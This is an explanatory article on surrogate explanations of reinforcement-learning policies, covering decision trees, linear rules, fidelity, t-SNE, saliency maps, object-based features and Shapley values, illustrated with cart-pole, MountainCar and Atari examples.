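# Surrogate explanations for policies with high-dimensional observations

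## What are a policy, an observation and a surrogate explanation?

A surrogate explanation describes how a trained computer agent behaves, using a second, simpler model built to imitate the agent. The method is used mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. What the agent has learned is usually stored in a neural network, and people can learn little about it by looking at the network's numbers. So researchers train a small decision tree, a short formula or a few if-then rules to make the same choices as the network, and read those instead. Because the simpler model is only an imitation, the explanation may not describe the network accurately.

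### Cart-pole and the basic terms

A toy problem from a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson can introduce the vocabulary. A pole is hinged at its foot to a cart that runs along a frictionless track, and the task is to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right. Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice problems for reinforcement learning, describes the standard version in *Cart Pole*. At every step the controlling program receives four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right, always with the same force. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle, or after 500 steps.

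The *agent* is whatever chooses the pushes, and each push is an *action*. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. Cart-pole pays +1 per step, so the *return*, the total reward over an episode, is just the number of steps the pole stayed up, 500 at most. (An older version stops at 200, and some published results have that ceiling.)

The *state* is everything that affects what happens next. The *observation* is the part of the state, or the picture of it, that the agent receives. In standard cart-pole the two are the same, because the four numbers the agent receives and the push it chooses determine the next movement. They differ when the agent doesn't receive all four numbers. *Implementing Online Reinforcement Learning with Clustering Neural Networks* (2024) includes a version in which the agent receives only the pole's angle, sorted into six intervals.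 A pole leaning three degrees right and falling then looks the same as one leaning three degrees right and swinging back up, so the agent has to treat them alike. The best it can do is push towards the lean. Papers often write *s* for both the state and the observation, and the formulas below do the same.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that turns an observation into an action, so π(s) is the action the agent takes when it observes s. Some policies give probabilities instead, such as 0.9 for pushing left and 0.1 for pushing right. For comparisons, researchers can use the more likely action. Learning means searching for a policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual formal definition of this goal, which also lets later rewards count somewhat less than earlier ones.

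### Why the weights do not explain the policy

Kundu (2026) used a cart-pole network with four inputs, two middle layers of 64 units and two outputs in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. Each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before it and adds a constant. The units in the middle layers then apply a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The network has 4,610 adjustable numbers: 4 × 64 + 64 for the first layer, 64 × 64 + 64 for the second and 64 × 2 + 2 for the outputs. This is small compared with the network in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which had 38,531 for the same task.

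Anyone with the 4,610 numbers can compute the push for any observation. But the pole's angle enters through 64 separate weights, and its effect on the push depends on the other three inputs at that moment, so no single weight corresponds to a statement like "push left when the pole leans left". A weight's place in the list has no meaning either, because reordering the units of a middle layer, together with their connections, leaves the network computing the same function. A layer of 64 units has 64! such orderings.

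Large language models can now extract some information from a policy's raw weights, but identifying the policy's task falls far short of stating the rule by which it picks actions. Kundu pasted the weights of four Atari game policies into a prompt, and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, though never for Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it did this largely by finding which bytes of the console's memory had large weights and matching them to memory maps it had already learned. It failed in all ten attempts on cart-pole, where Kundu had padded the inputs and outputs so that the network's size would not reveal the task. The model mostly guessed whichever benchmark had the padded shape. Claude also repaired a failing policy for another control task by editing its weights, but the repaired network implemented a textbook controller, which is closer to replacing a policy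 than to reading one.

### The surrogate

A surrogate is a second model, g, that takes an observation and returns an action, as π does. It comes from a restricted class of models that a person can read, and is chosen from that class because its actions match those of π. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls it "an interpretable substitute for an agent's opaque policy". If the class were not restricted, the best surrogate would be a copy of the network, which would match π perfectly without explaining it.

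Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that the field has no agreed measure of readability. Most researchers do accept some notion of simulatability, meaning how easily a person can work out the model's output by hand. For a tree, this can mean following it to one action or reading the whole tree, which is much more work. A very deep tree can also be harder to understand than a compact network, so the restriction normally covers the model's size as well as its kind, as in "decision trees with at most 16 leaves".

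A decision tree is a chain of yes/no questions, usually about one feature each, that ends in a leaf holding an action. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, got near-optimal returns on cart-pole with four leaves, using only the direction in which the pole leans and the direction in which it turns. Here is a tree of that general shape, with a round threshold of two degrees put in for illustration:

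```
Is the pole turning to the left?
  yes: Does it lean more than 2° to the right?
         yes: push right
         no:  push left
  no:  Does it lean more than 2° to the left?
         yes: push left
         no:  push right
```

The rule is to push in the direction the pole is turning, unless the pole already leans more than two degrees the other way. In that case, the rule is to push towards the lean, to bring the foot of the pole back under the top.

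The thresholds matter more than they seem to. Vos and Verwer describe their tree path by path: if the pole leans and turns left, go left; if it leans and turns right, go right; if the two disagree, go towards the side the pole is on. Taken literally, these rules amount to "always push towards the lean", which needs only one question and two leaves. The two halves of their tree were almost, but not exactly, equal, so any contribution from the turning speed must lie in the exact thresholds, which this description leaves out.

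There is also no single tree for a given policy. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, found that a tree fitted to a cart-pole network grew far larger than the task required unless they limited its growth. Their last pruning step cut it from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, reached the full return of 200 with a tree containing only one question, on a variant of the task where the cart also has to travel right.

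A linear rule works differently. It multiplies each observed number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and acts on the sign of the total. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) prints a cart-pole program with a weight of 60 on the pole's angle, 3.5 on its angular velocity, 1.0 on the cart's position and 0.8 on the cart's velocity. The program has extra conditions, for example near the ends of the track. A plain linear rule with the same four weights would be:

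push right if 60 × angle + 3.5 × angular velocity + 1.0 × position + 0.8 × velocity > 0; otherwise push left

Positive numbers mean "to the right", and angles are in radians. The rule multiplies the pole's angle, the pole's rotation speed, the cart's position and the cart's speed by their respective weights and adds the results. It pushes right if the total is positive and left if it is negative. One degree of lean adds about 1.05 to the total, roughly as much as the cart being one unit off centre on a track that ends at 2.4.

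A person can work out this policy's action by hand in a few seconds. If the pole leans 0.02 radians to the right but is turning left at 0.5 radians per second, and the cart is in the middle and drifting right at 0.2, the total is 1.2 − 1.75 + 0 + 0.16 = −0.39. The total is negative, so the policy pushes the cart left, even though the pole leans right. With more than two actions, a linear policy computes one such sum per action and picks the action with the largest sum. Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley. It has three sums, each over the same two observed numbers.

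### Fidelity

The standard measure of how well g imitates π is *fidelity*, the share of tested observations on which the two choose the same action:

fidelity(g) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[g(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)]

Here s₁ to sₙ are the tested observations, and the bracket equals 1 when the actions agree and 0 when they differ. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) give this formula in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* for models that choose among a fixed set of answers, and compute it on observations not used for fitting.

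Suppose the linear rule above is the policy and the four-leaf tree is its surrogate. In the case just worked out, both push left, which scores 1. In a second case, the pole leans 0.05 radians (almost three degrees) to the right while turning left at 1 radian per second, and the cart is at rest in the middle. The linear rule gives 3.0 − 3.5 = −0.5 and pushes left, but the tree pushes right because the lean exceeds two degrees, so the score is 0. If the two agreed on 940 of 1,000 observations, fidelity would be 0.94. When actions are amounts, such as a torque, they hardly ever match exactly, so researchers can report the average squared difference instead.

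A surrogate's fidelity is how often it copies the network, which its return doesn't measure. Before pruning, Ringer and Tokic's cart-pole tree averaged a return of 488, compared with the network's 500, but this only measures how well the tree balances a pole. Measured fidelity depends on which observations the test includes.

A faithful surrogate can reveal features of a policy that are hard to find otherwise. Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted a tree from a cart-pole controller and saw that its pushes depended on the cart's position, although the physics of balancing is the same anywhere along the track. The tree also treated left and right differently. They attributed both to the simulation, which always began from a similar position with the pole typically falling left first, and warned that the controller might do badly from other starts. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using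 Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) reports a rule, extracted from a cart-pole network, that does not use the cart's velocity. This does not show that the network ignores velocity too, because, as Milani and colleagues write, "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy".

### Global or local, afterwards or from the start

A *global* surrogate is meant to approximate the policy in every situation the policy meets. A *local* surrogate covers only situations close to a chosen one, and its fidelity is measured only on observations from that region. In the four-leaf tree, when the pole leans less than two degrees either way, the action depends only on which way the pole is turning. When it leans five degrees, the tree always pushes towards the lean, whichever way the pole is turning. A local explanation at five degrees would therefore give a correct rule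 that leaves out turning, but it would be a mistake to apply that rule to a nearly upright pole. Local surrogates can be very simple because they cover so few situations. However, as Bastani, Kim and Bastani note, the reader has to check them one decision at a time, whereas a global surrogate lets the reader inspect the policy as a whole.

Researchers also separate *post-hoc* explanations, which are made for a policy that has already been trained, from *intrinsically* interpretable policies, which are readable from the start. The two can look identical. Vos and Verwer trained their tree directly on the task, without a network, so the tree is the policy rather than a surrogate, and anything true of the tree is true of the policy. The trees of Ringer and Tokic imitate a network, so a statement about one of these trees is only a conjecture about the network until it is checked. *Interpretable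 Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, classifies tree-based explanations of deep reinforcement learning as post-hoc approximations and calls for more work on policies that are interpretable themselves.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older in engineering, where surrogates save computing time. Simulating the airflow around one wing design can take hours or days, so engineers fit a faster approximation, called a surrogate, metamodel or emulator, to a limited number of simulation runs and explore that. A policy network computes its actions almost instantly, so its surrogate instead saves effort for the person trying to understand the policy.

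In the 1990s researchers began extracting if-then rules and decision trees from neural networks and other trained models; Breiman and Shang's "born again trees" date from 1996. *Model Compression* (Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) trained small models to reproduce the outputs of large ones, mainly to save computing resources, a practice later called distillation. Bastani, Kim and Bastani applied tree extraction to a cart-pole controller in 2017. In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama combined compression with imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's choices. They wanted trees that a computer could check for safety more than trees that people could read. By 2025 Kohler and colleagues had fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to trained networks in a single study, across control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games.

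## Why can a policy with many inputs not be plotted?

A policy with two inputs can be plotted with one input along each axis and the colour at each point showing the action. A policy with eight inputs would need eight axes. Researchers therefore plot parts of such a policy, averages, or examples of its behaviour, all of which leave out some of what a full map would show.

### A map of a two-input policy

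In the linear MountainCar policy that Kohler and colleagues print, the two inputs are the car's position and velocity, and the largest of three sums decides the action:

```
push left:    0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
no push:     −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
push right:  −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
```

Positions run from −1.2 to 0.6, with the valley floor near −0.5 and the goal, a flag, at 0.5 on the right-hand slope. Velocities run from −0.07 (fast to the left) to 0.07 (fast to the right). Suppose the car is at −0.5 and moving right at 0.02. The three sums are −0.526, −0.076 and 0.600, so the policy pushes right. If the car is instead moving left at 0.02, the sums are 0.707, −0.979 and 0.271, and the policy pushes left. Near the valley floor, then, the policy mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which is how a car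 too weak to climb the hill directly builds up speed.

The whole policy can be drawn as a map with three regions, with position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis. A straight line rises from a velocity of about −0.04 at the left edge to about +0.03 near the flag. The policy pushes left below the line and right above it, except in a wedge in the top right corner, where it doesn't push at all. There the car is already climbing fast enough to coast to the flag under the game's standard physics.

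Unlike the two calculations, the map also shows that the policy can push a car left while it is still moving right. At position 0, partway up the right-hand slope, the line is at a velocity of 0.013. A car moving right more slowly than that gets a push to the left, back down the hill for another run-up. Anyone can check this, or the policy's action for any other observation it could receive, by finding the point on the map.

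### Counting the cells

At ten values per axis, the MountainCar map has 10 × 10 = 100 cells. Each further input multiplies the number by ten, so cart-pole's four inputs need 10,000 cells. Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to set it down on a pad, has eight inputs. That would give 10⁸ cells, but two of the inputs only record whether a leg is touching the ground, so about four million are enough. BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot with 24 inputs, needs 10²⁴.

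Lunar Lander's cells are easy for a computer to fill in but hard to show to a person, because a flat plot has room for only two inputs. The game's eight inputs make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and each plot of a pair has to hold the other six inputs at fixed values. With ten values for each of those six, one pair would need a million plots.

Policies that take images as input are much harder to plot. Agents for Atari games commonly receive the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 inputs and almost 400 million pairs of inputs. A plot of one pair would show only how the action depends on the brightness of two pixels, which is of little use. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses these frames to 16 numbers before fitting a surrogate, but a grid with ten intervals per number would still have 10¹⁶ cells.

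The count exaggerates the problem in one respect, since most combinations of inputs never occur. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the states an agent can reach lie on a lower-dimensional surface. The dimension of this surface grows at most linearly with the number of action dimensions, however many inputs there are. The proof covers deterministic tasks and wide two-layer networks, and measurements on simulated robots also point to low-dimensional structure. This should make it easier to fit a surrogate, which only has to be accurate in states the policy reaches. Plotting the policy is still difficult, though, because the surface for a robot with several motors can have more than two dimensions, and if it is curved, no two of the original inputs will serve as its axes.

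### Why slices and averages mislead

Two obvious ways to plot a many-input policy are a slice and an average, each with two of the inputs as axes. A slice holds the remaining inputs at chosen values. An average, which statisticians call a partial dependence plot, shows how often the policy takes each action across many values of the remaining inputs. Both can mislead the reader even when they are computed correctly.

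A made-up policy has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each independent of the others and as likely to be positive as negative. The policy pushes right when x₁ × x₂ × x₃ is positive and left when it is negative. At the point x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.8 on the average plot of x₁ and x₂, the product of these two inputs is 0.4, so the policy pushes right when x₃ is positive, which is half the time. At x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 0.8, the product is −0.4, so the policy pushes right when x₃ is negative, which is also half the time.

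| Signs of x₁ and x₂ | Slice at x₃ = 0.5 | Slice at x₃ = −0.5 | Average over x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | right | left | right 50% of the time |
| Opposite | left | right | right 50% of the time |

Every point on the average plot is 50%, and by symmetry the plots for the other two pairs are also 50% everywhere. A reader would conclude that none of the inputs matters, although reversing the sign of any one of them always reverses the action. A reader who saw only the slice at x₃ = 0.5 would instead learn the rule "push right when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign", which is wrong for half of all observations.

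In real policies, an input's effects will rarely cancel this neatly, so the average usually shows some effect. But a flat plot can mean either that an input is irrelevant or that its effects cancel, and only further tests can tell which. Milder versions of this problem are common. In the four-leaf cart-pole tree, the direction of turning matters only when the pole is nearly upright, and an average over all leans would hide this.

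Averages can also include situations that never happen, such as a lunar lander high above the ground with a leg touching it. A network's response to such an input may be unrelated to its normal behavior. Qian and colleagues guard against this by defining their averages over states that the policy visits.

### Projections onto a plane

A researcher can project all the inputs onto two new coordinates instead of choosing two inputs to plot. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) describes a tool that draws each observed number as a separate line over time, beside a picture of the scene. Deshpande and Schneider doubted that people would find this display intuitive for a robot arm with many joints. They ruled out plotting the agent's stored experiences directly, because each has at least four dimensions, and used a projection instead.

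The usual method is t-SNE. It computes how similar each pair of points is in the original space, then arranges the points on the page to match those similarities as closely as possible. *RoboFFT* (2026), for example, uses it to compare a robot policy before and after further training. Each point represents a short sequence of actions, 28 numbers in all. The plot shows how the two policies' actions spread out, but it has no axis for the observations that led to them.

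t-SNE is good at showing clusters that really are well separated. The trouble is with reasoning backwards from the picture. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that for any dataset with clear clusters there is another, with clusters as weak as one likes, that yields exactly the same t-SNE pictures. The reason is simple. The similarity of two points depends on exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is their distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, divided by the sum of the same expression over all the other points. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, which cancels. Squared distances of 1 and 9 therefore give the same picture as 1,001 and 1,009, although in the second case all the points are almost equally far apart.

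Adding a single point in the middle of the data can break up a clearly clustered t-SNE plot. t-SNE also often places distant outliers inside ordinary clusters, which is a serious drawback for a policy because the unusual situations are often the ones a reader most wants to find.

Li and Mossel (2026) show in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that part of the problem affects every method of flattening. If points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any map onto a bounded region of the plane puts nearly every point very close to another that was originally far away. Observations from a real policy are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so the result is closer to a worst case than a prediction for them. Still, two neighbouring dots may represent very different situations, and a border between two colours of dots may not correspond to any border in the inputs.

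Linear projections are easier to interpret, but what they show depends on the chosen directions. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) plots a controller's training error over its weights, and the same surface looks like a basin along one pair of directions and a shallow arch along another.

### Saliency maps

For policies that receive images, the most popular visualization is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over the frame. One way to make it is to blur a small patch, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the image. Bright areas mark where the change was large. People tend to read the map as showing what the agent is paying attention to, and to build a story about its strategy from that.

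Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how well evidence supports such explanations. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps to explain agents, and only three had further experimental evidence. They then tested some of the explanations themselves in versions of Atari games where they could move objects.

A famous claim about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map lit up at the tunnel, but when researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the bright area didn't reliably move with it, so the tunnel alone could not explain the brightness. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it or made it count down. These changes hurt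 the agent's play to different degrees, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The researchers concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that most studies still interpret a few frames by eye and seldom test the interpretation. They instead add up the saliency on each object, which gives a number they can compare across agents. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents' scores collapsed almost completely during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Recolouring the wall and the score display affected neither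 group.

The recolouring is good evidence that the DQN agents depend on how the bricks look. Beylier and colleagues say that saliency profiles alone can't establish whether a policy uses a feature. Checking the maps by computer instead of by eye also has problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that some saliency methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, and that tests of the maps depend on choices such as what replaces a deleted region.

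Even a perfectly accurate saliency map would not show how the policy uses the inputs it highlights. Shapley values, which Qian and colleagues compute for their agents, are similar to saliency maps but numerical, and they have the same limitation. Calculating them involves revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting each input with the average change it makes to the expected action. If right counts as +1 and left as −1, the expected action of the three-input policy stays at 0 until the last input is revealed, then jumps to +1 or −1. Each input comes last in a third of the orders, so each receives a third of the credit.

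That is better than the flat averages because it shows that all three inputs matter. But the values for one observation don't identify the policy's rule. When all three inputs are positive, each gets +1/3, but each would also get +1/3 under a different policy that pushes right whenever at least two inputs are positive. If one input then turns negative, the two policies choose opposite actions.

### Selected states and video clips

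Another approach is to show a manageable number of real situations. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents an interface called PolicyExplainer and tests it on a simulated HIV treatment task. The policy receives six measurements, such as the amount of free virus, and chooses one of two kinds of drug, both or neither. The measurements vary continuously, so the researchers kept only the 568 states with the highest importance scores. A grid with ten values for each of the six inputs would have a million cells, and 568 states would fill less than 0.06% of them. The researchers name the limited number of states as a weakness of the interface and say it can't yet handle Atari games.

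PolicyExplainer also lets the user ask why the policy took an action, why it didn't take another, and when it takes a given action. It answers these questions with a decision tree fitted to the policy, so the part of the interface that explains decisions is already a surrogate. The tree agreed with the policy in at least 99% of cases, but Mishra and colleagues deliberately fitted it as tightly as possible to the states they had and measured agreement on those same states. For the HIV task, this agreement is weak evidence of how well the tree would match the policy on a patient outside the 568.

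Video summaries make a similar selection. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Saulières describes in his survey, picks out moments where the agent's own value estimates suggest that the choice of action matters, and shows what happened just before and after. Ordinary play may not include the most revealing moments, so Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search for starting positions that produce varied behaviour, including behaviour where the agent is unsure. (The "surrogate" in their title is a stand-in score for how informative a demonstration is. They explicitly don't fit a simpler model to the policy.)

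Clips have the advantage of showing the original policy rather than an imitation, but the viewer has to guess the rule, and several rules may fit the same clips. A summary can also be right about each part but wrong about the whole, as *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns for teams of agents. For example, two robots might both go to door A 20% of the time and otherwise split up, with each equally likely to be the one at door A. Each robot then goes to door A 60% of the time, so a summary of each robot's most likely choice would show both going there, which is the least common of the three outcomes.

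How much a viewer appears to have learned also depends on the test. In a user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants read a written summary or watched HIGHLIGHTS clips, then chose which of three videos showed the same agent. One agent pursued its goal, one was short-sighted and one acted at random. People could pass this test without being able to predict what any of the agents would do in a new situation.

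### What a rule adds

Predicting the policy's actions in new situations is a harder test. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) proposes it as one way to score a summary. The test fits a classifier to imitate the policy, then measures how much probability the classifier gives to the policy's actions in states outside its training data. Such a classifier is a surrogate, except that it need not be readable.

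A readable surrogate shows a person the rule itself. For the three-input policy, a decision tree that tests the sign of each input in turn has eight leaves and matches the policy exactly. Having many inputs can still be a problem, since the same kind of rule with twenty inputs would need about a million leaves. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable their surrogates were. But many policies can be approximated with far fewer tests than they have cells.

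The rule also covers observations that nobody has looked at. For the inputs 0.3, −0.7 and −0.2, the reader follows the tree through one positive and two negative signs and predicts a push to the right. A t-SNE plot cannot show this observation until someone computes a new plot, and a collection of clips may contain nothing like it. The reader can test the tree's prediction by putting the same three numbers into the original policy. If the policy pushes left, the tree is wrong for that observation.

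## What should the surrogate take as input when the policy sees images?

A decision tree that took the same 28,224 brightness values as an Atari policy would be unreadable. Each test would compare one pixel of one frame with a threshold, for example "pixel 41 of row 17 in the third frame is brighter than 0.3". In Pong, where each player slides a paddle up and down to hit a ball, the rule "move up if the ball is above the paddle" needs only one test on the difference between two heights, but a tree over pixels would need separate tests for all the places where the ball and the paddle might be.

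When the policy sees images, researchers usually give the surrogate a short list of features instead. A function h computes these features from the frames s, and the surrogate g chooses an action from h(s). Fidelity is then the share of tested observations for which the surrogate chooses the same action as the policy π, so that g(h(s)) = π(s).

The choice of features puts a ceiling on fidelity. Suppose 100 tested observations all have the same features, and the policy goes left in 70 of them and right in 30. A surrogate has to give the same answer to all 100, so it can match at most 70. In general:

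highest possible fidelity = Σ_z P(z) × max_a P(π(s) = a | h(s) = z)

z ranges over the possible feature lists, and P(z) is the share of tested observations with that list. A small tree can also fall well short of the ceiling if the features contain the right information but using it takes many tests.

The features can be named objects in the scene, quantities that an expert has designed, or numbers that a network has learned.

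### Named objects

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues applied VIPER, their tree-extraction method, to a Pong policy. The original policy was a network that chose its moves from images. The tree instead received eight named quantities: the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's own paddle. The paper lists all eight but gives the total as seven. Both the network and the tree, which had 769 nodes, got the maximum score of 21.

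The opponent's paddle isn't on the list. The perfect score shows that a player can win at Pong without looking at it, but the network may still have used it, and the tree couldn't show that if it did.

Bastani and colleagues had to decide in advance which quantities mattered. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) automated this decision. Their program shrinks each frame to 105 × 80 pixels and treats the most common colour as background. It then groups the remaining pixels into *sprites*, which are connected regions of a single colour, such as a ball or a paddle. A sprite's lowest, leftmost point gives its position, and the change in position since the previous step gives its velocity. The program doesn't name the sprites, but a person can usually recognise them from their shapes.

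The original policies were networks trained with an algorithm called Rainbow on 13 games. Sieusahai and Guzdial fitted trees to 25 episodes per game and tested them on five new ones, which differed in how long the agent waited before its first move. They also ran a version in which the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. These are some of the results:

| Game | Agreement in new episodes | The same, with random repeats |
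|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Pong | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65.3% |
| Demon Attack | 67.8% | 64.6% |
| Boxing | 58.0% | 76.2% |

The second column is probably the better guide to unfamiliar situations. Without the random repeats, Atari games involve little or no chance, so a new episode may closely resemble an old one. In Space Invaders, agreement was only 78.9% in cross-validation on the first 25 episodes, and a tree would be unlikely to do so much better on data that were really new.

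Demon Attack and Boxing break the program's assumption that each object has one colour and a stable shape. A boxer's moving arm creates a new shape, and therefore a new sprite, every few frames, so there is little data about each sprite. In Breakout, the ball and paddle have the same colour, so they merge into a third sprite whenever they touch. One test near the top of the tree uses the position of this merged sprite.

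Sieusahai and Guzdial prove that dividing a frame into sprites loses no information, since the frame can be reconstructed from them. But the poor result on Boxing shows that this isn't enough. They attribute that result partly to the lack of features for objects' relative positions. The tree receives both boxers' coordinates but not the distance between them.

Sieusahai and Guzdial tested whether the policies depended on the sprites their surrogates used. Using a set of 100 trees per game, they changed the values of the most important sprites to alter the surrogate's prediction as much as possible, without consulting the policy. The policy then changed its action in 72% of cases on average, from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man. This is some evidence that policy and surrogate rely on the same objects, but the paper gives no figure for changes to unimportant sprites, and a policy that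 reacts to almost any disturbance would also score highly.

Later researchers could take the objects from OCAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), software that lists each object's category, position, size and colour. It finds objects either by their colours in the frame or by decoding the console's 128 bytes of memory, which is about 50 times faster. On seven games, the objects decoded from memory matched those found by colour with an average score of 94%, where 100% would mean no missed or extra objects. Two neural networks that discover objects by themselves scored 77% and 31%.

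OCAtari's lists leave out the background, which includes the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so a surrogate built on them can't test whether there is a wall to the left, as any human player would want to. A tree could in principle represent the walls through tests on Ms. Pac-Man's coordinates, because the walls don't move within a level, but it would need tests for each corridor. Delfosse and colleagues warn that the omission can cause problems in this game, and OCAtari supplies the image along with the list.

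Even with suitable objects as input, how well a tree performs depends on the form of its tests. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues fitted trees to OCAtari's object coordinates. At the sizes they tried, no tree that tested one coordinate at a time came close to the original policies' scores. When they also allowed tests on the difference between two coordinates, trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the original policies in six of eight games.

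Testing differences between features can make a tree much smaller. Suppose the heights of a ball and a paddle can each take 20 values. A test on the difference separates "ball above paddle" from everything else with two leaves. A tree that tests one height at a time has to approximate the diagonal border with a staircase, which takes at least 39 leaves.

But adding differences between pairs of features greatly increases the number of inputs. Some games have up to 200 features, which make almost 20,000 pairs, and the fitting program ran out of memory. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues solved this by removing features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of Pong's paddles. In Seaquest, this cut the list from 172 features to 54.

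Inputs are easier to name when the policy's own input already encodes objects. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on a version of Super Mario. Its input was 2,400 zeros and ones recording which of 24 things (a brick, a red coin, nothing and so on) occupied each square of a 10 × 10 grid around Mario. Each number has an exact meaning, so the extracted rules have the form "if there is a brick in this square and a red coin in that one, go right". To make the printed rules more readable, Coppens and colleagues kept only the squares ahead of and above Mario. The policy still received the other squares, so the printed rules could not show any use it made of them.

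### Features designed by an expert

An expert can design features that save the tree such detours. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) designed such features for simulated drones that search a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and send each other messages. Each drone observes 14 numbers, including its position, its velocity and whether it can detect a target. Although these observations aren't images, trees fitted to the 14 raw values had the same problem and agreed with the policy only 78.2% of the time.

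Farooq and Iqbal then designed 50 candidate features in three groups. Adding 15 spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised fidelity to 89.4%. Another 20 features describing messages and neighbours raised it to 94.7%, and 15 about the task, such as the time remaining, brought it to 97.9%. The trees had the same maximum depth throughout, so the gain came from the inputs. (Adding the groups in another order might have divided the gain differently.)

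Part of the gain comes from the messages of nearby drones, which the network uses along with the 14 values to choose its action. A tree without the messages lacked some of the policy's input, so adding them raised the maximum fidelity it could reach. A distance computed from two positions makes information easier for the tree to use, but doesn't add any if the tree already has both positions.

Designed features can also contain information the policy doesn't receive. Farooq and Iqbal compute distances from the simulator's record of target positions, but a drone detects a target only within a range of two. The trees test the distance to the nearest target more often than any other feature, in 18% of all splits. When that target is out of range, the drone can't measure the distance, although the network may have information about the target's position from memory or a message. A split on this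 distance may therefore predict the action well but misdescribe how the network chose it.

The trees used only 32 to 38 of the 50 candidates, but each had about 1,800 internal nodes, so the whole tree is far too large for a person to understand. Farooq and Iqbal mainly wanted trees that a computer could verify.

### Shapley values and SILVER

For a task with no obvious list of objects, a network can learn the features. The researcher then has to find out which of them matter. Several recent methods do this with the Shapley values described earlier. For input i, the formula is:

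φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

There are n inputs, and C runs over every set of inputs that doesn't include i. The term v(C) is the policy's expected output when only the inputs in C are known, so the last bracket is the change from also revealing i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

Two inputs, A and B, can be revealed in two orders. Suppose a policy pushes right with probability 0.4 when neither input is known, 0.7 when only A is known, 0.5 when only B is known and 0.9 when both are known. Revealing A adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so A's Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Revealing B adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so B's Shapley value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.5, the full rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

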